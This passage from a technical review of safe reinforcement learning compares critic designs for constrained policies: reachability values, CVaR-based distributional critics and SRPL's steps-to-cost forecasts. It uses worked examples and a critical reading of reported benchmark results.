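Earlier reachability methods mostly learned the safest possible policy and ignored the task. Yu and colleagues' method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), also optimises task return. The policy maximises return subject to $V^{\pi}(s) \le 0$ from feasible starting states, and minimises the worst violation from infeasible ones. Because the constraint applies to every feasible starting state separately, RCRL replaces the single multiplier with a network that outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. This multiplier settles at a finite value where the policy can satisfy the constraint, and elsewhere rises towards a cap until reward has little effect on the policy.

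Yu and colleagues first checked the learned feasible set on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the agent controls within limits. A numerical solver can compute the true feasible set for this system, and the learned one matched it closely. They then had a simulated quadrotor follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted range of heights. RCRL learned a policy that stayed within the range and tracked the circle accurately there. An agent with a limit on expected cost earned more reward but left the range. In navigation tasks from Safety Gym, RCRL also satisfied the constraints best of the methods tested.

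These comparisons change both the safety signal and how the critic combines it over time. Yu and colleagues give the expected-cost agents a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, while RCRL learns from the graded $h$. In the navigation tasks, they computed $h$ using distances estimated from simulated laser readings. Some of the improvement may come from this richer signal rather than from replacing a sum with a maximum. RCRL is also designed to be safe only after training, and it commits more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible set.

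Ganai and colleagues identify three weaknesses in RCRL. First, the maximum gives a weak training signal, because a policy gets credit only for removing the worst violation. A trajectory with violations of sizes 3, 1, 1 and 1 has the same value as one with a single violation of size 3. Second, and for the same reason, an agent outside the feasible set may keep committing small violations indefinitely, even if it could return to safety. Third, the method assumes deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy, but in a random environment almost every state may carry some chance of a violation.

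Their own method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), replaces the yes-or-no question of feasibility with a probability:

$$\phi^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\max_t \mathbf{1}\{s_t \text{ is unsafe}\}\Big]$$

The maximum is 1 if the trajectory contains any violation and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the probability of ever committing a violation. A safety critic estimates a discounted version of this probability. A state belongs to the policy's feasible set when $\phi^{\pi}(s) = 0$.

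RESPO weights return by $1-\phi^*(s)$ and expected cumulative cost by $\phi^*(s)$, where $\phi^*$ is the violation probability under the safest policy. If that probability is 0.2, return gets a weight of 0.8 and avoiding cost a weight of 0.2. RESPO goes back to cumulative cost because the maximum was bad at steering an agent back to safety. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments with a discount factor close enough to 1, the optimal policy re-enters the feasible set whenever some policy can. The method needs both the violation probability and the cumulative cost, each predicted by a critic that outputs one number.

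### The Constraint Aggregation Function

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, propose a critic that combines features of the two approaches. They write $x$ for the state. Their Constraint Aggregation Function (CAF) starts by merging all present violations into one number $H(x)$, using a log-sum-exp rule that can approximate the largest of them. It then converts $H$ into a score between 0 and 1, where $k$ controls how quickly the score rises:

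$$s(x) = 1 - e^{-k H(x)}$$

The critic propagates this score back through time:

$$F(x) = s(x) + \gamma\,(1 - s(x))\,\mathbb{E}[F(x')]$$

One can read $s(x)$ as the probability that the trajectory ends at $x$. Suppose the present state is safe, the next two states each have $s(x) = 0.5$, and all later states are safe. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last unsafe state has $F = 0.5$, the one before it has $F = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.725$, and the present state has $F = 0.9 \times 0.725 \approx 0.65$.

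$F$ always lies between 0 and 1. Let $w_t$ be the weight remaining at step $t$, with $w_0 = 1$ and $w_{t+1} = w_t(1 - s_t)$. Without discounting, step $t$ contributes $w_t s_t = w_t - w_{t+1}$, the weight lost at that step, so the contributions sum to at most the initial weight of 1. Discounting only reduces the contributions, and none of them is negative. An ordinary cost critic has no such ceiling, because an agent that keeps violating the constraint keeps adding to its total.

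If the dynamics and the policy are both deterministic, $F(x) = 0$ exactly when $x$ is in the policy's feasible set. Hao and colleagues note that the proof extends to a random policy, for which $F(x) = 0$ means that the policy stays safe with probability one. The result applies only to the current policy, so $F$ can be positive in a state where this policy brakes too late but another would brake in time. It also requires the exact violation measure. The practical algorithm uses a smooth approximation that is slightly above zero even in safe states, so it treats a small positive threshold as the boundary. Ganai and colleagues' proof implies that expected cumulative cost is zero on the same states. CAF differs from expected cumulative cost in its output range and in how it treats states that lead to violations.

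The parameter $k$ determines that treatment. When $k$ is very large, any violation scores 1, and $F$ becomes the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. The recursion is then the one Srinivasan and colleagues used for their 2020 safety critic. When $k$ is close to zero, $F/k$ approaches the discounted sum of $H$, which is what an ordinary cost critic with graded costs predicts. CAF therefore covers a range between the two older designs. A severe violation reduces the weight of everything after it, so CAF is more informative about avoiding violations than about recovering from them, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge.

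They also changed how the critic affects the policy. Their algorithm, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), compares the policy change that would raise return with the one that would lower $F$, instead of using a multiplier. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. For example, a policy with two parameters might have a return-raising direction of $(1, 0)$ and a risk-lowering direction of $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The corrected directions are $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, and their average, $(0.32, 0.64)$, improves both objectives. Hao and colleagues prove that a small enough step along such a direction raises return and lowers risk, assuming exact gradients and smooth objectives.

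Their main test is an emergency-braking problem much like the one above. The task cost penalises hard braking, abrupt changes in acceleration and remaining speed, and the car must not reach the obstacle. After 1,600 updates, CCPO was safe from all 15 starting states, with a mean gap of 1.05% between its task cost and the optimum. CPO was also safe from all 15, but its mean gap was 39.44%. The other three baselines failed to stop in time from at least one starting state. The boundary CAF learned followed the true limit of safe braking over most of the state space but deviated in regions the agent had rarely visited.

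Hao and colleagues then ran four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium with five random seeds. Two of the baselines help separate the effect of the critic from the effect of the policy update. PCRPO also projects conflicting gradients but does not use CAF. Feasible region iteration (FRI) uses the binary predecessor of CAF with a different learning algorithm. Each cell gives the violation rate and the mean return.

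| Task | CCPO | PCRPO | FRI | CPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal | 4.91% / 23.72 | 42.79% / 22.03 | 4.78% / 18.09 | 50.17% / 22.37 |
| CarGoal | 0.48% / 28.61 | 11.88% / 24.87 | 6.56% / 30.71 | 46.89% / 12.68 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.30% / 25.06 | 16.82% / 8.78 | 8.29% / 10.06 | 4.79% / 25.67 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.49% / 13.86 | 6.62% / 15.24 | 83.55% / 25.86 | 26.12% / 17.70 |

CCPO beat PCRPO on both measures in three tasks, which suggests that the critic contributes something beyond the projection. But the two methods also weight their projected gradients differently, so the comparison does not isolate the critic's effect. CPO's high violation rates are harder to interpret. A limit on expected cost allows some violations unless the limit is zero, so CPO may have been satisfying its constraint.

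Despite its complexity, CAF returns one number per state. It addresses which scalar to use and gives the policy no extra input.

### The same value as a filter

A reachability value can also stay in use after training. FAITH, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, describe, keeps safety out of the task policy's objective altogether. Its critic estimates the reachability value of each action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A second network, the filter, receives the action that the task policy proposes and outputs the action that the robot executes. The filter trains on the loss

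$$\|a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{nom}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ Q_h(s, a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\big),$$

where $a_{\text{nom}}$ is the proposed action, $a_{\text{exec}}$ is the executed one and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions that the critic predicts to be unsafe. The task policy trains on reward alone, with the filter in place, so it learns to work around the corrections.

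If no action is safe, the same loss favours the action with the smallest predicted peak violation. A perfectly trained filter chooses an action whose predicted peak violation is within $D^2/\lambda$ of that minimum, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions. With $\lambda = 100$ and a single control between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 0.04.

CAF evaluates the safety of the current policy, including its mistakes, while FAITH's critic approximates the best achievable safety. The best achievable safety is the appropriate standard for a filter, because a filter based on the safety of a policy that makes mistakes would intervene far too early.

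Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a double integrator whose reward was highest outside the permitted positions. Across three seeds, FAITH stayed safe from every feasible start. Its return was −220.6, against −219.4 for the analytically optimal controller. RCRL varied widely between seeds on the same task. FAITH's result depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. At a quarter of the maximum $\lambda$, it was safe in only 0.01% of episodes that began from feasible states.

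On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected regions, FAITH was safe in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's return. A filter built by hand from a simplified model of the robot was safe in 99.71% of episodes, with practically the same return. When the robot was pushed at the start, FAITH's safety rate was 85.45%, compared with 84.52% for the best version of the hand-built filter. FAITH did this by letting the robot fall away from the protected region, and its return was lower. Neither experiment includes a constrained agent with an expected-cost critic, so the results show that a reachability value can work on a complicated robot, but not that it works better than cumulative cost. Zhang and colleagues say that discounting, the finite penalty and learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee.

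### Predicting a distribution of costs

Reachability values address the problem of summing costs over time, but they do less about averaging over episodes. RESPO's probability is itself an average, and it counts a scratch and a wreck equally. A distributional critic instead predicts the probability of each total cost, and the algorithm then chooses which part of the distribution to constrain.

The usual choice is CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes. Let $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ be the $\tau$-quantile of the total cost $Z$, the value that the cost stays at or below with probability $\tau$. Then

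$$\text{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}[Z] = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{1-\varepsilon}^{1} F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Tetteh and Fleming imagine a policy with a cost of 100 in ten of 100 episodes and none in the rest. Its CVaR is 100 for the worst 10% of episodes and 40 for the worst 25%, because the larger group also contains 15 episodes with no cost. Under a limit of 25, the policy's mean cost of 10 is acceptable, but both CVaR values are too high. With $\varepsilon = 1$, CVaR equals the mean.

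To learn the quantiles, the critic takes $\tau$ as an extra input next to the state and action. The training target has the same form as an ordinary cost critic's, but the target and the prediction each refer to a randomly drawn quantile. The difference between them is

$$\delta = c + \gamma\,Z_{\tau'}(s', a') - Z_{\tau}(s, a).$$

The loss multiplies the size of the error by $\tau$ if the prediction was too low and by $1-\tau$ if it was too high. For $\tau = 0.9$, it penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The prediction therefore rises until only about a tenth of the targets lie above it, which makes it the 90% quantile. This method is called quantile regression. In practice, researchers measure the size of the error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so that a few extreme targets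 do not dominate the update. To estimate CVaR for the worst 10%, the algorithm averages the critic's predictions for several values of $\tau$ between 0.9 and 1.

In most of these methods, the policy never receives the distribution. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) introduces SL-SAC, which trains its policy to maximise the predicted reward plus a bonus for varied actions, minus $\lambda$ times the estimated CVaR, a single number that summarises the critic's many quantiles. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is an exception, because its policy also receives as input how the cost so far ranks among the costs it could have incurred.

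CVaR is sometimes taken over critics rather than outcomes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains several critics to predict the probability that a walking robot stays up for the next few steps, and takes CVaR over the most pessimistic critics. This guards against errors in the critics but does not measure how bad a fall would be.

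### SL-SAC

SL-SAC has one distributional critic for cost and an ensemble of ordinary critics for reward, which it trains with added noise to keep them diverse. It updates the multiplier from recent experience:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}[\text{recent episode costs}] - d)\big)$$

If the recent episodes look like Tetteh and Fleming's example and the limit is 25, the mean cost is 15 below the limit and the cost of the worst 10% is 75 above it. An update based on the mean therefore lowers the multiplier in proportion to 15, while one based on the worst 10% raises it in proportion to 75. Keswani and colleagues use measured costs for this update rather than the critic's estimates, because a critic that underestimates the tail would keep the penalty too low. Gao and colleagues found the same bias in ordinary cost critics.

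They also prove that if the root-mean-square error of the critic's predicted quantiles is $e$, the error in CVaR over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes is at most $e/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This bound is looser for the rare outcomes that motivate the method. With $e = 1$, it allows an error of 2 for the worst 25% of outcomes and 10 for the worst 1%.

Across ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds, SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven, including one tie. On the task with a four-legged ant under a speed limit, its mean cost was 3.57 and its return was 3,104, compared with 10.60 and 2,846 for Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an older distributional method. The three tasks where SL-SAC did not have the lowest cost all involved navigation. On one of these, PointGoal1, SL-SAC earned about twice the return of WCSAC, but its mean cost was 16.93, compared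 with 3.17 for WCSAC. The main results give mean cost, not CVaR, so they don't show whether the worst episodes improved.

Keswani and colleagues came closer to testing the choice of number by varying only $\varepsilon$, using values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$, cost often oscillated around the limit or exceeded it, and smaller values reduced average cost without an apparent loss of return. But CVaR is never below the mean, so holding CVaR to 25 is stricter than holding the mean to 25. The experiment did not include an ordinary agent with a lower limit, which might have reduced average cost just as well. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1, no method met the constraint, although SL-SAC settled at a lower average cost than the baselines.

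### ORAC and the guarded maze

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small maze in which the two kinds of limit require different behaviour. The short path to the goal normally has a cost of 2, but the cost is 20 if a guard is present, and the agent cannot observe the guard. The long path always has a cost of 4 and earns less reward. The cost limit is 5.

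The short path has an expected cost of $0.85 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 20 = 4.7$ if the guard appears with a probability of 15%, and 3.8 if the probability is 10%. Both are within the limit, so an agent with a limit on the mean should take the short path. The worst 5% of trips along it all have a cost of 20, so an agent with a limit on the CVaR for that 5% should take the long path. A more accurate expected-cost critic would not change the first agent's choice, because the short path is correct under a limit on the mean.

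A better measure of risk can leave an agent with a worse policy. The risk-neutral agent, SAC-Lagrangian, took the short path in every run. WCSAC, which constrains CVaR, learned the long path in 60% of runs at the higher guard probability and 30% at the lower one, and took neither path in the rest. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that in those runs it overestimated the cost of the long path and so never explored it enough to correct the estimate.

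Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), trains several quantile critics and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. For each cost quantile, it subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from their mean prediction, which lowers the estimated cost of actions the critics disagree about. For reward, it adds a multiple instead. These optimistic estimates affect only which actions the agent tries during training. ORAC learned the long path in all ten runs at the higher probability and in eight of ten at the lower one. It had some help, because McCarthy and colleagues had placed a small bonus reward in one corner of the maze to encourage the agent to explore that route.

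ORAC and WCSAC performed similarly in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10. On PointGoal1, when both constrained the worst half of outcomes, ORAC had a mean cost of 4.9 and a reward of 34.2, and WCSAC had a mean cost of 5.0 and a reward of 33.8. SAC-Lagrangian had a reward of 35.1 and a mean cost of 15.5. It exceeded its limit on mean cost, which is easier to meet than a limit on the worst half, so its results are a poor guide to what expected-cost agents can achieve.

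Caution reduced reward more in CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent manages a building's energy use and has to prepare for random power cuts. The cost measures departures from a comfortable temperature, with a limit of 720 for a month. McCarthy and colleagues report a mean cost of 629.6 for ORAC and 772.6 for SAC-Lagrangian, but ORAC's reward was much lower, at −1,299 compared with −606. ORAC's reward was still higher than WCSAC's, which was −1,418 at a similar mean cost.

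### The three states again

The three states from the first section have the same expected cost. A has a 10% chance of a cost of 1 at the next step, B has the same chance of that cost ten steps ahead, and C has a 1% chance of a cost of 10 at the next step. The alternative measures distinguish between these states in different ways.

| Measure | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost, no discount | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
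| Probability of any violation | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Expected discount at first violation, γ = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| CVaR of the worst 10%, no discount | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR of the worst 1%, no discount | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The third row shows what CAF computes with a binary violation indicator. Each entry is the probability of a violation times 0.9 raised to the number of steps until it occurs. By this measure, A is the most dangerous state, B is less urgent and C is the safest. CVaR for the worst 1% ranks C as far more dangerous than the others and does not distinguish A from B. With a discount of 0.9, as a learned distributional critic might have, the CVaR values for A, B and C become 0.9, 0.35 and 9, which separates A from B but still ranks C as the most dangerous.

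A graded CAF would not reverse its ranking of A and C if $H$ were just the size of the violation. C's violation is ten times as large as A's but a tenth as likely, and its score $s$ is less than ten times as high because $s$ rises less than in proportion to $H$. C's expected score therefore stays below A's, though it approaches A's as $k$ approaches zero.

CVaR depends just as much on its own setting. When $\varepsilon = 0.1$, CVaR covers the worst 10% of outcomes and all three states tie again, because C's worst 10% combines the 1% of outcomes with a cost of 10 and another 9% with no cost. A designer who picks this setting therefore treats A and C as equally bad, just as under the expected-cost limit.

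Data cannot settle which row is right, because the rows measure different things. The third row suits a robot whose first fall ends the task, since the time until that fall may be all that matters. The last row is closer to what the owner cares about when a machine can survive many scratches but not one crash.

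## The case for giving the policy a forecast of danger

In most methods that change what the critic predicts, the policy still chooses its action from the state alone. Mani and colleagues' method, Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), trains a second network to produce a steps-to-cost forecast and gives it to the policy as an extra input. SRPL leaves the cost limit and the mechanism that enforces it unchanged, so a designer can add SRPL to almost any constrained algorithm.

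### Early failures and timid agents

Mani and colleagues argue for SRPL on the grounds that constrained agents often become too cautious to do their task. A new agent often violates its constraints and incurs penalties before it has found much reward. It may then learn to avoid a whole region as dangerous and never collect the experience that would correct the mistake. Mani and colleagues link this to primacy bias, the tendency of deep reinforcement learning agents to overfit their earliest experience. They object to filters like those of Srinivasan and Bharadhwaj because these prevent failures by restricting exploration further.

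The paper illustrates the problem with a simulated hand, trained with CPO to turn a pen to a target orientation without dropping it. At lower cost limits, the hand dropped the pen less often but also did less of the task, and at a limit of 0.01 it learned not to move at all. A drop ends the episode, so that limit allows one drop in 100 episodes, and keeping still may be an easy way to meet it. The experiment shows that strict limits produce timid agents, but it doesn't show that early penalties are the cause.

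Mani and colleagues argue that an agent could explore more boldly if it could tell risky states from harmless ones. They predict a distribution rather than a scalar because they think a scalar cannot reflect exploration risk, uncertain dynamics and open policy choices together.

### Island Navigation

Before learning any such forecast, Mani and colleagues tested whether perfect safety information would help. They used Island Navigation, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Water brings a penalty and ends the episode, and only the goal gives a reward. To stop the agent from memorising a route, they made four versions with different starts, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode.

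Both agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the return of each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. One received only an image of the whole grid, while the other also received the true distance to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps.

The DQN without the distance learned low values for every state, safe or not. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start, which kept it out of the water until the episode timed out after 100 steps. The DQN with the distance learned low values for cells next to water and high values for cells three steps away. It explored more of the island and converged to an optimal policy.

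The result supports giving the policy a safety input, but not the claim that a scalar is too simple, because the distance to water is itself a scalar. The test conditions also favored this approach, because the distance was exact and available from the first step, whereas a learned forecast is uninformative until the agent has learned from some failures.

Mani and colleagues also tested an established remedy for primacy bias, which is to reset the agent during training so that it can learn afresh. A DQN with resets failed far more often than an ordinary one and performed little better. They conclude that resets are too dangerous for safety-critical tasks. The result also raises a question about whether early lessons were the main thing holding the agent back. If they were, erasing them should have improved its final behaviour, unless it relearned the same lessons from stored experience.

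### How SRPL builds the forecast

After each episode, SRPL labels every visited state with the number of steps to the next violation, up to a horizon $H$. If the next violation after step $t$ comes at step $t'$, the label is

$$\delta_t = \min(t' - t,\ H),$$

and if no violation follows, the label is $H$. The method then groups the labels into bins of width $b$. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, who applied SRPL to recorded traffic, write the rule as

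$$y_t = \min\big(\lfloor \delta_t / b \rfloor,\ \lfloor H/b \rfloor - 1\big),$$

where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down. The table applies it to a 12-step episode with one violation, at step 9, using a horizon of 8 and bins of width 2.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps to next violation | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | none | none |
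| Label | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Bin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The last bin, bin 3, combines two different situations. The first four of its six states come six to nine steps before the violation, while no violation follows the last two.

A network $S_\nu$, the steps-to-cost model, takes a state and outputs a probability for each bin. It trains as an ordinary classifier by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the correct bin:

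$$L(\nu) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log S_\nu(y_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

The loss for a state is 1.39 if the network gives the correct bin a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it gives 0.5. Suppose the agent has visited one state ten times, and the outcome fell into bin 0 once, bin 1 twice and bin 3 seven times. The forecast with the lowest loss is (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.7), the observed frequencies. The policy receives the state together with the network's forecast vector. When the input is a camera image, SRPL appends the vector to the features a network has extracted from the image.

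In the Safety Gym tasks, Mani and colleagues used a horizon of 80 steps and bins of width 4, so the policy received 20 extra numbers. In their other tasks the horizon was 40, so it received 10. How often the forecasting network is updated matters because each update also changes the policy's input. With algorithms such as CPO, which hold the policy fixed while collecting a batch of experience, they could update the forecast more often than the policy. This destabilised training with algorithms that update the policy at every step, so they updated the forecast much less often for those.

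The labels near the end of an episode are too optimistic. If an episode stops at a time limit, a state five steps before the end gets the label for 80 safe steps, although the agent observed only five. In a 1,000-step episode, this can affect the last 79 states. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) trains a model to predict how long a robot will take to align a tool, and handles a similar problem by marking failed attempts as censored. This records only that the robot had not succeeded by the time limit. SRPL could treat unfinished safe stretches the same way.

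### The forecast for states A, B and C

With the Safety Gym settings, a perfect forecast for the three states would be as follows, assuming that no other violation is possible.

| State | 0–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–11 steps | 12–75 steps (16 bins) | 76 steps or more, or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 10% chance of a cost of 1 at the next step | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B: 10% chance of a cost of 1 ten steps ahead | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
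| C: 1% chance of a cost of 10 at the next step | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

The forecast separates A from B but, unlike a discounted cost critic, doesn't treat B as the smaller risk. The policy could therefore learn to brake hard in A and change course gradually in B.

C appears ten times safer than A, as it does with a safety critic, because the labels record when a violation happens but not how bad it is.

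The forecast also doesn't meet the standard that Mani and colleagues set for it. A's forecast is (0.10, 0, …, 0.90) whether the risk comes from a slippery floor or from a half-trained policy. The forecast therefore adds information about timing, but it doesn't separate uncertainty about the environment from uncertainty about the policy's choices any better than a scalar does.

### Results over five seeds

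Mani and colleagues added SRPL to several algorithms and trained each version with five random seeds. In the driving task, the agent has to get through traffic without collisions. In PointButton1, the robot from PointGoal1 has to press the right buttons while avoiding hazards and moving objects. The table gives the results for CPO, with the paper's cost rates converted to cost per 1,000 steps.

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with SRPL |
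| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand manipulation | Return | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 |
| Hand manipulation | Failures during training | 6,667 ± 363 | 4,797 ± 931 |
| Driving | Success rate | 0.088 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.34 |
| Driving | Total cost during training | 2,715 ± 366 | 1,997 ± 151 |
| PointGoal1 | Return | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 |
| PointGoal1 | Cost per 1,000 steps of training | 16.1 ± 1.2 | 14.9 ± 0.3 |
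| PointButton1 | Return | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 |
| PointButton1 | Cost per 1,000 steps of training | 16.4 ± 0.6 | 15.3 ± 0.5 |

The differences are large, but results vary a lot between runs. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds, the gain in PointGoal1 return is about 3 times its standard error, and the gain in driving success is about 2.4 times its standard error. A spread of 0.34 around a success rate of 0.47 means some of the driving agents were far better than others.

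The consistency of the results is more persuasive than any single result. Mani and colleagues also tested the PID-Lagrangian method, Sauté, and CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. SRPL improved both average task performance and average safety in all 16 combinations of four algorithms and four tasks. Some of the gains are tiny compared with the spread. For example, CRPO's total driving cost fell from 2,966 ± 732 to 2,889 ± 549.

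Adding SRPL on PointGoal1 raised CPO's return by 86% but lowered its cost by only 7%, which fits the claim that SRPL mainly makes agents less conservative. A looser cost limit could also do this, so Mani and colleagues trained CPO with a range of limits on the hand task and on a walking task with a four-legged robot. With SRPL, CPO earned more return for a similar number of failures, so the benefit on these tasks did not come only from tolerating more risk.

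Weak baselines may have left a lot of room for improvement. Plain CPO reached its destination in fewer than one in ten driving episodes, and Mani and colleagues had to lower the permitted size of each policy update before the baselines would train stably on that task. They also tuned SRPL's settings, such as its batch size and update frequency, but mostly used published values for the baselines. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's driving tests, SRPL lowered CPO's success rate.

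In independent work on PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming found that three algorithms without a forecast earned returns of about 25, with mean costs of 47 to 52 per episode, while CPO earned 2.9 with a mean cost of 19. The return for CPO with SRPL falls between 2.9 and 25. This comparison is rough because the cost limits differ and Mani and colleagues merged the robot's sensor readings for different kinds of object into one.

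### Whether the agents met their budgets

The budget for PointGoal1 and PointButton1 is a cost of 10 per episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps, as in Safety-Gymnasium, the costs in the table can be read as averages per episode. CPO with SRPL then averaged 14.9 on PointGoal1 and 15.3 on PointButton1, both well over the budget. The PID-Lagrangian method and Sauté came closer, at 10.4 to 10.8 with SRPL, but every agent's average exceeded the budget on both tasks.

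These averages cover all of training, including early mistakes, so they don't show that the final policies broke the limit. An agent that averaged 30 for the first quarter of training and exactly 10 afterwards would have an overall average of 15. Mani and colleagues show how episode cost changed during training only in plots, and they conclude from these that SRPL helped agents satisfy the constraint sooner.

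For the other two tasks, the reported safety figures are totals over training, but the limits apply per episode. The hand may drop the pen in at most one episode in ten, and the driving agent may incur an average cost of at most 1 per episode. A total of 4,797 drops could be within the hand's limit or over it, depending on the number of episodes and when the drops occurred. The totals are therefore evidence that SRPL makes learning safer, but they can't establish that the trained agents are safe enough.

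### Improvement without anticipation

A clear improvement in safety would not prove that an agent had used a forecast to anticipate danger. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example from simulated driving. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, to compare each rendered scene with descriptions of good driving and of imminent crashes. The score for good driving adds a bonus to the reward, and the score for danger enters the multiplier update. The policy receives neither score as an input.

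In the heaviest traffic, the share of episodes with a cost above four times the budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. Some of this improvement may have come from driving less, since 28.6% of episodes with the CLIP signals had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% without them. In the lightest traffic, the share of very high-cost episodes rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. Tetteh and Fleming also examined the 40 steps before each collision in a separate racing task. They found no CLIP signal that rose as the collision approached, and the danger score had almost no effect on the multiplier.

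SRPL more plausibly anticipates violations, because its network is trained directly on the time until one occurs and the policy receives the network's output. One could test this by running the agent on new episodes and comparing the predicted number of steps to a violation with the actual number, especially just before violations.

### A forecast that depends on past policies

Mani and colleagues call their representation state-centric, meaning that it describes the state and not the current policy. Their example is driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, which is dangerous whoever is driving. But the number of steps until a collision depends on whether the driver steers back. The steps-to-cost model learns from episodes that many past policies produced, so its forecast averages over their behaviour.

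Suppose early policies entered a nearby hazard on half of their visits to some state, and the current policy does so on only 5%. If four fifths of the stored visits come from the early policies, the forecast gives a violation probability of $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.41$. The agent's early failures therefore exaggerate the warning it receives now, which is close to the problem that SRPL is meant to solve. A reachability value for the safest possible policy avoids this because it depends only on the state and the environment, but it is harder to learn.

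Mani and colleagues recognise the trade-off. A forecast trained only on the current policy's episodes would cover too few states, and in their ablation it helped less than one trained on the mixture. A forecast trained on all past experience would reflect policies the agent stopped using long ago. As a compromise, they use a fixed-size memory that discards the oldest episodes first. In the example above, the forecast would fall towards 5% as the early visits dropped out of the memory.

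Discarding old episodes could cause a different problem later in training. Once the policy reliably turns away from a cliff edge, recent episodes contain few falls, and the forecast for the edge drifts towards "safe". That forecast is accurate for the current policy, but it no longer provides a warning for a new policy that behaves differently there. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives some support to this concern. It treats failure data as essential for training a risk predictor, and when those data were removed, robots acting on the predictions succeeded less often and collided more.

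### Long corridors, severity and the choice of action

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that SRPL has difficulty with danger that develops over a long time. They describe a one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. An agent that enters the track can't avoid that state, but the entrance looks safe in the forecast because the violation is many steps away. If the track is 100 steps long and the horizon is 80, a perfect forecast puts all its probability in the last bin, just as it would for a state with no danger. A perfect cost critic with a discount factor of 0.99 would give the entrance a value of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so in this case the single number would reflect a danger that the longer vector misses.

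They argue that such tracks are unusual for robots and other agents that face serious risks. Their driving experiments fit this view, since longer horizons improved results only up to about 50 steps. Other robots may need more notice. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies robots that act on camera images and written instructions, and finds that predictions of failure become more accurate as the chance of recovery shrinks. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the predictor gave a usable warning for 88% of failures, with a median lead time of 190 steps, but its false-alarm rate was 64%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut the false-alarm rate to 14%, but also cut usable warnings to 33% of failures and the median lead time to 70 steps. A longer horizon would let SRPL represent more distant danger but would not make that danger easier to predict.

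They also concede that the labels don't show degrees of harm. The labels treat a scratch and a wreck alike, and they don't distinguish a near miss from a wide margin, since neither is a violation. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) makes the same objection to binary collision labels in driving and replaces them with a score that rises as a vehicle comes closer to an unsafe interaction or stays near one for longer. Someone has to define what counts as close, as with the graded $h$ in reachability methods.

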